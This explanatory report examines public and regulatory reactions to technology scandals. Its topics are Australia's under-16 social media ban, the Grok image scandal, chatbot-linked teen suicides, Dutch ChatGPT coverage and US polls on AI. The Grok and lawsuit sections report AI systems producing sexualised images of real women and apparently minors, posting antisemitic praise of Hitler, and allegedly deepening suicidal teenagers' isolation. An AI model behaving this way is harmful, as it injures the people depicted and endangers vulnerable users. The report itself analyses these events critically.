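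Most of the children who kept accounts had not needed to trick the platforms. Half said that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 18% said that it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37% had listed themselves as 16 or over. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities. Social expectations changed a little, as the share who thought most children their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%. But the share of parents who didn't know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23% to 33%. The survey had no comparison group of children not covered by the law, and children normally use more social media as they get older, so the law's effect on account ownership may have been slightly larger than the figures suggest.

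Courtney Barnes and colleagues used older teenagers as a comparison in a *BMJ* study of 408 Australians aged 12 to 17. They found that more than 85% of under-16s were still on restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), which is consistent with the ban having a small effect. In a later *JAMA Pediatrics* study, 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 had kept or created at least one account, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Their daily use in July 2026 was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024.

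Bursztyn and colleagues tried to explain why compliance was so low. In March and April 2026, 63.8% of the 14- and 15-year-olds they surveyed had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of Australians aged 16 to 18. They used the older group's rate to estimate what the younger group's would have been without the law, which gives a compliance rate of $1 - 63.8/87.1$, about 27%. This measure is stricter than the law, because it counts a teenager who watches YouTube without logging in as not complying.

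They then asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to stop before they would stop themselves. On average, 14- and 15-year-olds said 68%, but they believed that only about 30% of their peers were complying. Teenagers who see fewer peers complying than they require have a reason to go back, and when they do, their friends see even fewer complying. From these answers, the researchers calculated that compliance would settle at around 15%. They also found that teenagers saw those who complied as less popular, whereas smokers in earlier decades became marginal in their social circles as the people around them quit. Bursztyn and Duckworth both hold shares in a company that makes tools for limiting screen time. Also, what teenagers say they would do may not match what they will do.

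Their prediction has held up so far. The same team's follow-up found that only 6% of underage users were still off the apps by mid-2026, down from as many as a quarter in the first months. IT之家's *澳大利亚全球首创青少年社媒禁令上路一周年，却仍能被假生日绕过* (2026) attributes that figure to a Reuters report published just before the law's first anniversary. It also describes a survey by the market research company Pureprofile, in which most parents supported the law but only 57% of parents of under-16s had tried to enforce it after five months. As with #DeleteFacebook, more people supported the cause than acted on it.

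So few children have left social media that the Australian results cannot yet show whether leaving would improve their mental health. The results do show that a widely supported law can have little effect on behaviour when companies enforce it loosely.

The government has responded with tougher enforcement. In March 2026 the regulator announced that it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). By October the communications minister, Anika Wells, had promised to take all five platforms to court, as The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026) reports. In December TikTok received the first fine under the law, for allegedly hindering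 the investigation, according to The Queenslander's *TikTok first to be fined under social media age ban* (2026). The law's poor results gave officials and journalists a reason to return to the subject, when attention might otherwise have moved on as it did after Facebook's fine.

Other governments also acted before the results were in. By June, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye were advancing similar legislation, according to Xinhua. The Australian government counted about 60 countries taking legislative steps by December, though that figure probably includes proposals at very different stages. The debate continues in Germany and the EU, and the Max Planck Society's *Social media* reports that 72% of teenagers would rather have an app that limits their daily screen time than a ban.

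### Why the research lags behind

Orben, whose cycle of technology panics ends with researchers starting again on a new device, has since proposed ways to break it in a 2025 *Science* paper with J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University. They blame the companies as well as the pace of research. Companies release products to millions of people and leave most of the safety research to academics, who have little money and poor access to the companies' data. Good evidence of cause and effect therefore arrives late or not at all. Governments hesitate to regulate without it, and the companies have little reason to pay for more. Products also change every week and adapt to each user, so a study may be out of date before it appears.

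Orben and Matias want public registries where people can report harm from technology, as drivers report car crashes. They also propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test remedies while research into the harm continues. Panels of experts or affected people would set the standard and lower it further for a company that obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests.

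In the argument over teenagers and social media, researchers could have tested age limits, time limits or changes to the feed in different places and compared the results, without first agreeing whether the correlation for girls is 0.06 or 0.20. Australia came close by surveying more than 4,000 children before its age limit took effect and planning to follow them for two years. But it introduced the limit everywhere on the same day, so there is no comparison group of Australian children the same age who aren't covered by the law. Starting a year earlier in some states would have provided one.

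Accepting a lower standard of proof also risks adopting rules that may not work. Publishers adopted the comic-book code without proof of harm, and nobody ever found out whether it protected children. Orben and Matias, by contrast, propose that governments test the remedy, but this is an advantage only if governments are willing to drop one that fails.

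## Grok's sexualised images and deaths linked to chatbots: what followed the outrage

The outcry against Facebook in 2018 drove away few users but led to a record fine and a 20-year order. Two later scandals over AI chatbots show which parts of that outcome repeat. In one, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. In the other, parents sued the makers of chatbots their children had confided in for months before dying by suicide. The Grok scandal broke within days, and the lawsuits have accumulated since 2024.

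### The scale of the Grok images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and at the time owned X. Anyone on X can call on Grok in a public thread, and it posts its answer there, including any image. Making a fake sexual image used to require a special tool, a photograph of the target and somewhere else to publish the result. On X a single request covers all of these steps, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out.

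xAI gave Grok image editing in December 2025, and requests exploded on 31 December, after Musk shared a joke picture of himself that Grok had made. From then until 8 January, a span of nine days, Grok posted over 4.4 million images. That was about 14 times its total for the previous nine days, which was 311,762. The figures come from Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for the New York Times. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

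Other counts differ because they used other definitions and dates:

- Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day in early January.
- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. About 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.
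- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, judged 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised, which implies about three million in all.

The campaign group also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true figure about a fifth higher or lower. The group counted swimwear as revealing clothing, so some of the images behind each of its estimates may have been legal. None of these counts measured how many of the adults shown had consented. Even the lowest total is very large compared with the 43,000 videos that the largest forum for sexual deepfakes held at its peak in 2023.

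### What xAI changed, and who kept using Grok

On 8 January X restricted image requests to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. On 14 January X said users could no longer ask Grok's public account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The account then ignored most such requests, though milder versions still worked, according to Conger and colleagues. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, which kept producing sexual images in private.

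Fontana and colleagues measured how much abuse remained on X between 19 February and 27 March, when the scandal had largely left the front pages. They sampled two million public conversations with Grok and examined 50,041 in which it had made an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 as likely abuse, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those examined. Excluding 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured, the rate was 2.94%. The rate varied from day to day but did not die away.

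The fall from roughly half of all images to 3% does not measure improvement, because the two figures count different things. The January studies counted every sexualised image. Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied, and they may have missed images that X had already removed. The 839 users responsible made up 4.2% of those who requested images. Nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases, so suspending a few accounts would have removed a substantial share of the abuse.

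In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such deepfakes were still on Grok's platform.

Despite the outrage, Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to data from the research firm Apptopia reported in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). An analyst credited X's heavy promotion of Grok. The publicity may also have helped, since downloads of the app surged just as the news broke (Kantrowitz, *Big Technology*, 2026). X's head of product said on 6 January that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history. He did not mention the images, and American forces had given people another reason to visit by capturing Venezuela's president three days earlier.

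Grok's downloads later fell nearly 60%, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Social Media Today. Its app was the second most used chatbot app in the world in January and the fifth by April, and its daily users fell from 13.9 million to 12.2 million between March and April, according to Aaj TV's *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). A delayed boycott is a poor explanation, since people disgusted by the images had most reason to leave in January. Other possible causes are that X had put some functions behind a subscription and that competitors were growing quickly. Some of the lost users may also have come for the images.

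### Blocks, inquiries and lawsuits

Officials responded to the images in quick succession. French ministers reported Grok to prosecutors on 2 January, and Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, followed by Malaysia and the Philippines. On 23 January, 35 American state attorneys general demanded that xAI stop. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. If news coverage followed these dates, coverage stayed high for about a month, twice as long as the average media storm of 2020 and 2021.

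The blocks were the quickest penalties and the first to end. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, Malaysia after twelve and Indonesia after about three weeks, once the company promised or introduced new safeguards. Reuters reporters testing Grok in early February could still get it to produce sexualised images of real people.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its inquiry on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to block a site. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in October. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a flaw unrelated to the reports about Grok. X fixed it at once, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without a finding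 to focus on illegal content such as intimate images shared without consent.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described this as a new phase in which the regulator would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom's own account is more cautious, saying that it was still gathering evidence and that it must publish provisional findings and hear X's reply before it can impose a fine. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the law also limits what Ofcom can do about chatbots that are not part of a social network. Those limits largely apply to Grok's own app.

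The European investigation has run for nearly as long. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had not decided the case, and the American government was pressing Europe to enforce the act less strictly.

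That same week an EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the old one. The ban applies to AI tools that no social network hosts, while the older act applies to the platform that spreads the images. But a second law does not help much if the Commission cannot finish a case about plainly illegal images under the first.

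Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had violated the country's privacy law. In April, Musk ignored a summons to a hearing in Paris, but prosecutors said they would continue without him. Victims also sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, filed a case in New York in January, three teenagers from Tennessee followed in March, and the British MP Jess Asato sued in June.

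### Garcia and Raine

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the technology. His death drew wide coverage only when she sued.

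In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output much as it protects video games, which the Supreme Court had recognised as speech in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, its 2011 ruling on violent games. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech. She allowed claims that the app was a defective product, to the extent that they concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. Her decision does not bind other courts, but it showed other families' lawyers that such a case could survive a motion to dismiss.

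Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. Their son Adam had died that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. They alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his isolation and that OpenAI had put user engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, replying in November that Adam had been at risk for years before he used it and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that month, four of them over deaths.

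People disagree about whether chatbots caused these deaths, and the question is hard to settle from a single case. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Some users of a service that large will die by suicide whatever it tells them, so the deaths alone do not show that chatbots raise the risk. But a low average risk would be no defence if a particular product had encouraged a particular child towards suicide. The lawsuits are about individual cases like that, which a count of deaths cannot settle.

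The Garcia case will not answer the question either, because no jury heard the evidence. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms.

### Product changes and companion-chatbot laws

The companies often announced changes when lawsuits or hearings put them in the news. Character.AI announced protections for minors on the day Garcia's suit became public, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI admitted on the day of the Raine suit that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month later. On 16 September 2025, hours before Garcia and Matthew Raine testified in the Senate, it announced plans to estimate users' ages.

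Some users were attached to GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. When OpenAI replaced it, their complaints led the company to bring it back for subscribers within days, and it then stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. ChatGPT kept growing throughout, from about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 to 900 million in February 2026.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to detect signs that a user is thinking about suicide, refer that person to crisis services, and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires operators to publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal users. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000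 per violation. From July 2027 operators must report every year to the state's suicide prevention office, so officials will keep receiving information on the subject long after the first lawsuits.

Garcia had campaigned for the California law. The governor signed it in October 2025, but on the same day vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. Neither law has a strong test of whether the reminders work, and a teenager who has grown attached to a chatbot usually already knows that it is a machine.

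### Why some scandals stayed alive

An earlier uproar over Grok led to no new law or fine. On 8 July 2025, days after xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised within the week. On 14 July the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

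| Scandal | When reaction was strongest | Use of the product | What continued afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | About a week in July 2025 | US share grew from 1.9% in January to 14% in December 2025 | Almost nothing |
| Grok's sexualised images | About a month from early January 2026 | Rose in January, fell by April | British and EU inquiries, private lawsuits, an EU ban |
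| Deaths linked to Character.AI | Short bursts in October 2024, May 2025 and January 2026 | The company itself shut minors out of open-ended chat | State laws; a suit by Kentucky, filed in the month of the settlement |
| Deaths linked to ChatGPT | Repeated bursts from August 2025 | Kept growing | Further lawsuits, state laws |

The antisemitic posts insulted millions of people, but hardly anyone could show a court a personal injury, and American law protects most hateful speech. The images and the deaths had identifiable victims with a legal claim. Lawsuits lead to filings, rulings and settlements at times editors don't control, and each one lets journalists tell the story again. Models in which a topic fades because its audience has seen enough of it leave out this mechanism.

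Outrage over a famous victim does not always produce a law. In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 47 million views before X removed it. Microsoft tightened an image tool, and senators proposed a bill that would let victims sue the makers of such images. It passed the Senate that July but died in the House. Swift did not bring a public lawsuit. The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, owed more to teenage victims and their mothers, who lobbied Congress for it. It makes publishing such images a crime, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the right-to-sue bill again in January 2026, during the Grok scandal.

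Like Stephen Lawrence's family in Britain after his murder, parents such as Garcia and the Raines have a reason to keep pressing their cases when the public has moved on, and lawyers' groups and other bereaved families help them do it. Psychologists disagree about how much more a single named victim moves people than a large number of victims does, but a named victim's family can also testify, file motions and call reporters.

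Regulators' deadlines keep a subject going more quietly. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes. X now sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how fast it reviews suspected hate and terrorist content, and the first report brought Grok back into the news in October. These dates produce much less coverage than the events of January did. They mostly occupy officials and specialist reporters, and nobody has shown that they keep the wider public angry.

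Legal proceedings can also continue for months without a result. By early December, eleven months after the first inquiries into the images, the European case had produced no decision, and Ofcom had issued no provisional findings as of its last update on its own investigation. New laws can have little effect. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums for making such images, which found that a new American rule had not suppressed activity there. A settlement can also keep the most informative evidence from the public, because a trial would have revealed Character.AI's internal records and the disputed evidence about what caused the deaths.

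## ChatGPT's first year in the Dutch press and in a panel survey

The scandals over Grok and companion chatbots had identifiable victims, who kept the cases going. ChatGPT arrived in November 2022 without such a scandal, so its first year is a clearer test of whether a new medium causes a moral panic just by being new. Dubèl and colleagues ran that test in the Netherlands.

They divide the start of a panic into two steps, in which people first come to see a technology as important and then as a threat. If ChatGPT was setting off a panic, Dutch news outlets should have written about it more, and more negatively, each month. Their readers should have come to expect a bigger and worse effect on society, and those who read the most negative coverage should have changed their minds the most.

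### Linking what people read to what they think

The researchers collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that eleven Dutch newspapers and news sites published between January and October 2023. Software translated every sentence that named ChatGPT into English and labelled it positive, neutral or negative about ChatGPT. An article's score is its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones, so an article with two positive, five neutral and three negative sentences scores −0.1. On 100 random sentences, the labels matched a human coder's fairly well, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

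The survey questioned the same Dutch adults several times. In the first wave they said how many days a week they used each outlet, and from the second wave on they answered questions about ChatGPT. The analysis starts with 1,212 people in January and February 2023 and ends with 750 in September and October.

A formula estimates the coverage each person probably saw:

$$E_{r,t} = \sum_i U_{i,r} \times A_{i,t} \times S_{i,t}$$

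$U_{i,r}$ is the number of days a week that person $r$ uses outlet $i$. $A_{i,t}$ is the number of ChatGPT articles the outlet published in the four weeks before survey wave $t$, and $S_{i,t}$ is their average score. Suppose a woman reads a newspaper five days a week and a news site two days a week. The newspaper ran 10 articles averaging −0.2, and the site ran 30 averaging +0.1. Her exposure is 5 × 10 × (−0.2) + 2 × 30 × 0.1 = −4. A man who reads only the site, every day, gets 7 × 30 × 0.1 = +21. The researchers could then check whether people like her became more pessimistic than people like him, given their views in the previous wave.

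### What changed in ten months

| | Jan–Feb 2023 | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 1,212 | 1,083 | 910 | 750 |
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Expected effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Direction of the effect (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

Awareness of ChatGPT rose to nearly 90%, partly because of news coverage. Among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, the model predicts that 54% of those who saw a lot of coverage would learn of it by the next survey wave, compared with 45% of those who saw little.

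The other predictions failed. News attention rose, then fell. Over the whole period it dropped by 0.05 standard deviations a month, which is only just significant by the usual test. A standard deviation here is an outlet's normal month-to-month variation, so the total decline over nine months was less than half the size of an ordinary fluctuation. The average tone of the coverage did not change, but the share of negative sentences fell by 0.07 standard deviations a month and the share of neutral ones rose by the same amount.

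Opinions moved slightly against the theory's prediction. From one wave to the next, the expected size of ChatGPT's effect on society fell by 0.09 standard deviations, and views of that effect became more favorable by 0.07. Each change is about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

The plain averages differ a little from the model's results. The expected effect rose by a third of a point between winter and spring and then levelled off. The model probably shows a decline because it compares each answer with the person's previous one, so it can only start in spring, just after the rise. Views of whether the effect would be good or bad became a quarter of a point more negative in spring and recovered by summer. The spring wave took place in March and April, around the time of a widely reported call to pause AI development, so the dip may reflect short-lived alarm. It may also reflect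 a change in who was answering, because only people who had heard of ChatGPT got the question, and many had only recently done so. The average view stayed below the midpoint of 4 throughout, which means the Dutch respondents were mildly pessimistic.

Exposure to negative news had no significant effect on these views. A person who saw one standard deviation more negative coverage was 0.01 standard deviations more pessimistic, or one or two hundredths of a point on the scale. The margin of error is about a tenth of a point either way, which seems to rule out a large effect. But the exposure measure is rough because it relies on the reading habits people reported in the first wave, not on a record of the articles they read. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

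### Why no panic appeared

Dubèl and colleagues offer three explanations. ChatGPT may differ from earlier media because people expected it to affect skilled workers most, whereas panics usually concern children and other vulnerable groups. Societies may also have learned from earlier panics, so that journalists report on new technology more calmly and governments start regulating sooner. In that case, theories of moral panic may describe a period that has ended, though the researchers are wary of such a sweeping conclusion. Finally, a panic may not have happened yet because few children were using ChatGPT in 2023.

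Later events favour the third explanation. The last interviews took place a year before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, and the lawsuits and state laws that followed were largely about minors. The Dutch result therefore applies to 2023, when the uses of chatbots that later caused the most alarm had hardly reached the news. The later events were mostly American and do not show that a panic broke out in the Netherlands.

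The study also left out hostility, one of the five standard criteria for a moral panic. Its questions covered how large an effect people expected and whether it would be good or bad, but not whether they were angry or whom they blamed. The sample came from an online panel, whose members may be more open to technology than other people, and more than a third of them had left by the last wave. Repeated questions about ChatGPT may also have made some people aware of it.

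Automated scoring can miss alarm too. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a close reading of De Volkskrant (one of the Dutch newspapers in the sample), the New York Times and Brazil's Folha, found that all three often compared AI to nuclear weapons. The software would not have scored such a passage if it didn't name ChatGPT. Coverage in one country also can't be assumed to match coverage elsewhere. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared six countries and found that their news outlets differed significantly in how often they covered each type of AI risk, except privacy and security.

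### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The loudest alarm of 2023 was about AI in general. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others signed at first, and a year later Aguirre (*The Pause Letter*, 2024) counted over 30,000 signatures. *Why They're Worried* (2023) describes the public reaction as "explosive", with weeks of argument about whether a pause was wise or even possible. Most of the attention went to a few famous signatories. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The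 heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Such warnings were not new. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database and found more than 2,000 articles in English since 2005 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". About 200 were in British newspapers, the first in 2007. The press covered Cambridge University's research centre on the subject in 2012, Stephen Hawking's warnings in 2014 and 2015, and Musk's in 2015 and 2017. The warnings grew louder over those years, and the number of articles in English rose noticeably from around 2017.

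Monthly counts from Spain show how the alarm of 2023 rose and fell. For *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) collected 2,705 articles about AI from six Spanish news outlets and counted statements about the risks of AI.

| 2023 | Articles about AI | Statements about risk | Statements per 100 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 234 | 80 | 34 |
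| May | 316 | 69 | 22 |
| July | 181 | 27 | 15 |
| August | 188 | 25 | 13 |
| November | 411 | 100 | 24 |

Talk of risk was most concentrated in April, the first full month after the pause letter, and had fallen by more than half by July. The Spanish summer break explains part of the drop in the number of statements, but it does not obviously explain why the remaining articles mentioned risk less often. The subject came back in November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman.

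García-Orosa and colleagues link the May figure partly to the extinction statement. But the statement came out two days before the end of the month, so it can explain little of that figure, and June was not one of the peaks. A more likely explanation is that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, left Google at the start of May and warned about the dangers of AI.

The Spanish and Dutch results conflict less than they seem to. The number of Spanish articles about AI quadrupled within a year, while Dutch articles naming ChatGPT became slightly rarer. A single product can lose its novelty while coverage of the broader issue grows, much as hashtags fade while a cause continues. The Dutch data also end in October, so they exclude the events of November.

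No AI company paused, but six months later Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) argued that the letter's organisers might be winning in the long run, because the letter had made it normal to express deep fears about AI.

### Whether extinction crowded out other harms

Critics such as Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in 2023 that talk of extinction took attention and money from harms that AI was already causing. Some commentators in the Spanish press added that AI companies encouraged this talk to avoid regulation. Later that year, an AI governance analyst who was closer to the people worried about extinction checked the claim about attention and money against several kinds of evidence.

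Google searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright were all higher after the warnings than before them, while interest in extinction had fallen back. In the analyst's model, which controlled for general interest in AI, when searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3, and most other topics showed no clear change. Funding did not obviously fall either, since the Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million in August 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. At the British summit, however, three of the four sessions on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.

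This is weak evidence that the warnings did no harm to other causes. The model assumes that nothing else affected searches for both subjects at once, which is unlikely in a year when AI was constantly in the news. Foundations may have decided on their grants months earlier. The Spanish counts are mixed as well. In April the newspapers carried 25 statements about risks to humanity and 24 about risks to individuals, such as surveillance or lost privacy. In May the counts were 31 and 17, which fits crowding out, but both kinds were common again in the autumn.

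### Coverage since 2023

Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the year by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, argues that "AI panic" peaked and then collapsed. Her main evidence is that California's governor vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models and that the lead author of the European Union's AI Act regretted how broad it had become. These are political defeats for campaigners, and they do not measure how much the press or the public worried.

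Coverage of AI's risks kept growing in at least one major newspaper. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of Wall Street Journal articles about these risks rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. The Journal's readers are investors, so the rise probably includes many articles about risks to companies.

Studies of tone disagree because they sample different kinds of coverage. Fabrizio Gilardi, Anita Gohdes and colleagues found that 46% of articles on generative AI were negative and that positive coverage had declined, according to the Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024). But a review of 30 studies of AI news in general, described by Nieman Lab, found that most reported largely positive coverage. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analysed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and rated 18.3% positive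 and 5.1% negative. The number of headlines peaked in October 2024 and January 2025 and then gradually fell. In Denmark, people who read 498 articles about AI in companies for the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) judged 47% positive. Stories about companies adopting a tool are likely to be more positive than stories about the tool itself, so the Danish figure is weak evidence of how the press covers AI's dangers.

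The argument over a pause has also outlasted the letter. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed AI professionals and analyzed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets from 2018 to 2024. They identify three main debates about AI, one of which is largely about whether to slow it down. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of several rival AI companies signed a statement on the subject in July 2026. They wanted Washington to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world "pace" AI development, but they did not yet ask any company to slow down.

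## Polls over time and the 2026 US midterm elections

Newspapers kept writing about AI's risks after 2023, but their readers may have stopped worrying long ago. Pollsters can check this by repeating a question in the same words. A single poll, even one with an alarming figure, cannot show whether alarm is growing or fading.

### Whether concern about AI has faded

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

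| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became famous. The changes since then are small enough to be sampling error. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9% over the whole period.

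Overall concern has held steady, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern has fallen 12 points since 2023 and is now only a little above its level before ChatGPT, roughly as theories of moral panic would predict. Among adults under 30, it has risen 13 points over the same three years. Grady and Castro, who described the tech panic cycle, expected fear to fade as people used the tool. But most adults under 30 use chatbots, and they are as likely to say the tools hurt their creativity as help it. Worry about jobs probably explains part of the rise, since 73% of this age group now expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

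In another series, concern faded and then came back. The polling company Gallup and Bentley University survey Americans on whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% said so in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In 2025, an analyst could reasonably have concluded that the fear was fading as expected. Concern returned even though familiarity kept growing, with 70% of Americans now calling themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, compared with 64% in 2024. The increase in concern was again fastest among young people.

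Quinnipiac University's polls found a similar rise. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). The university's release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that Americans were also using AI more.

Gallup, Pew and Quinnipiac put the share of Americans with a mainly negative view of AI in 2026 at 39%, 52% and 55%. Differences in wording probably explain much of that spread. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose. Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives, and Pew asks how AI makes them feel. Nobody knows which figure is the true level of concern, but each can be compared with the same pollster's earlier figures, and none of the three has fallen since 2025.

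Gallup's longest-running question on the subject, asked since 2017, is whether employed Americans worry that technology will make their own jobs obsolete in the near future. The share who worry stayed between 13% and 17% until 2021 and reached 22% in 2023 (Gallup, *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, 2023). It was 20% in 2025 and rose to 27% in August 2026 (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026), which dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026) calls a new high. The Russian state agency Sputnik adds that Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults between 3 and 24 August, and that 34% of those aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with 19% of those 45 and older.

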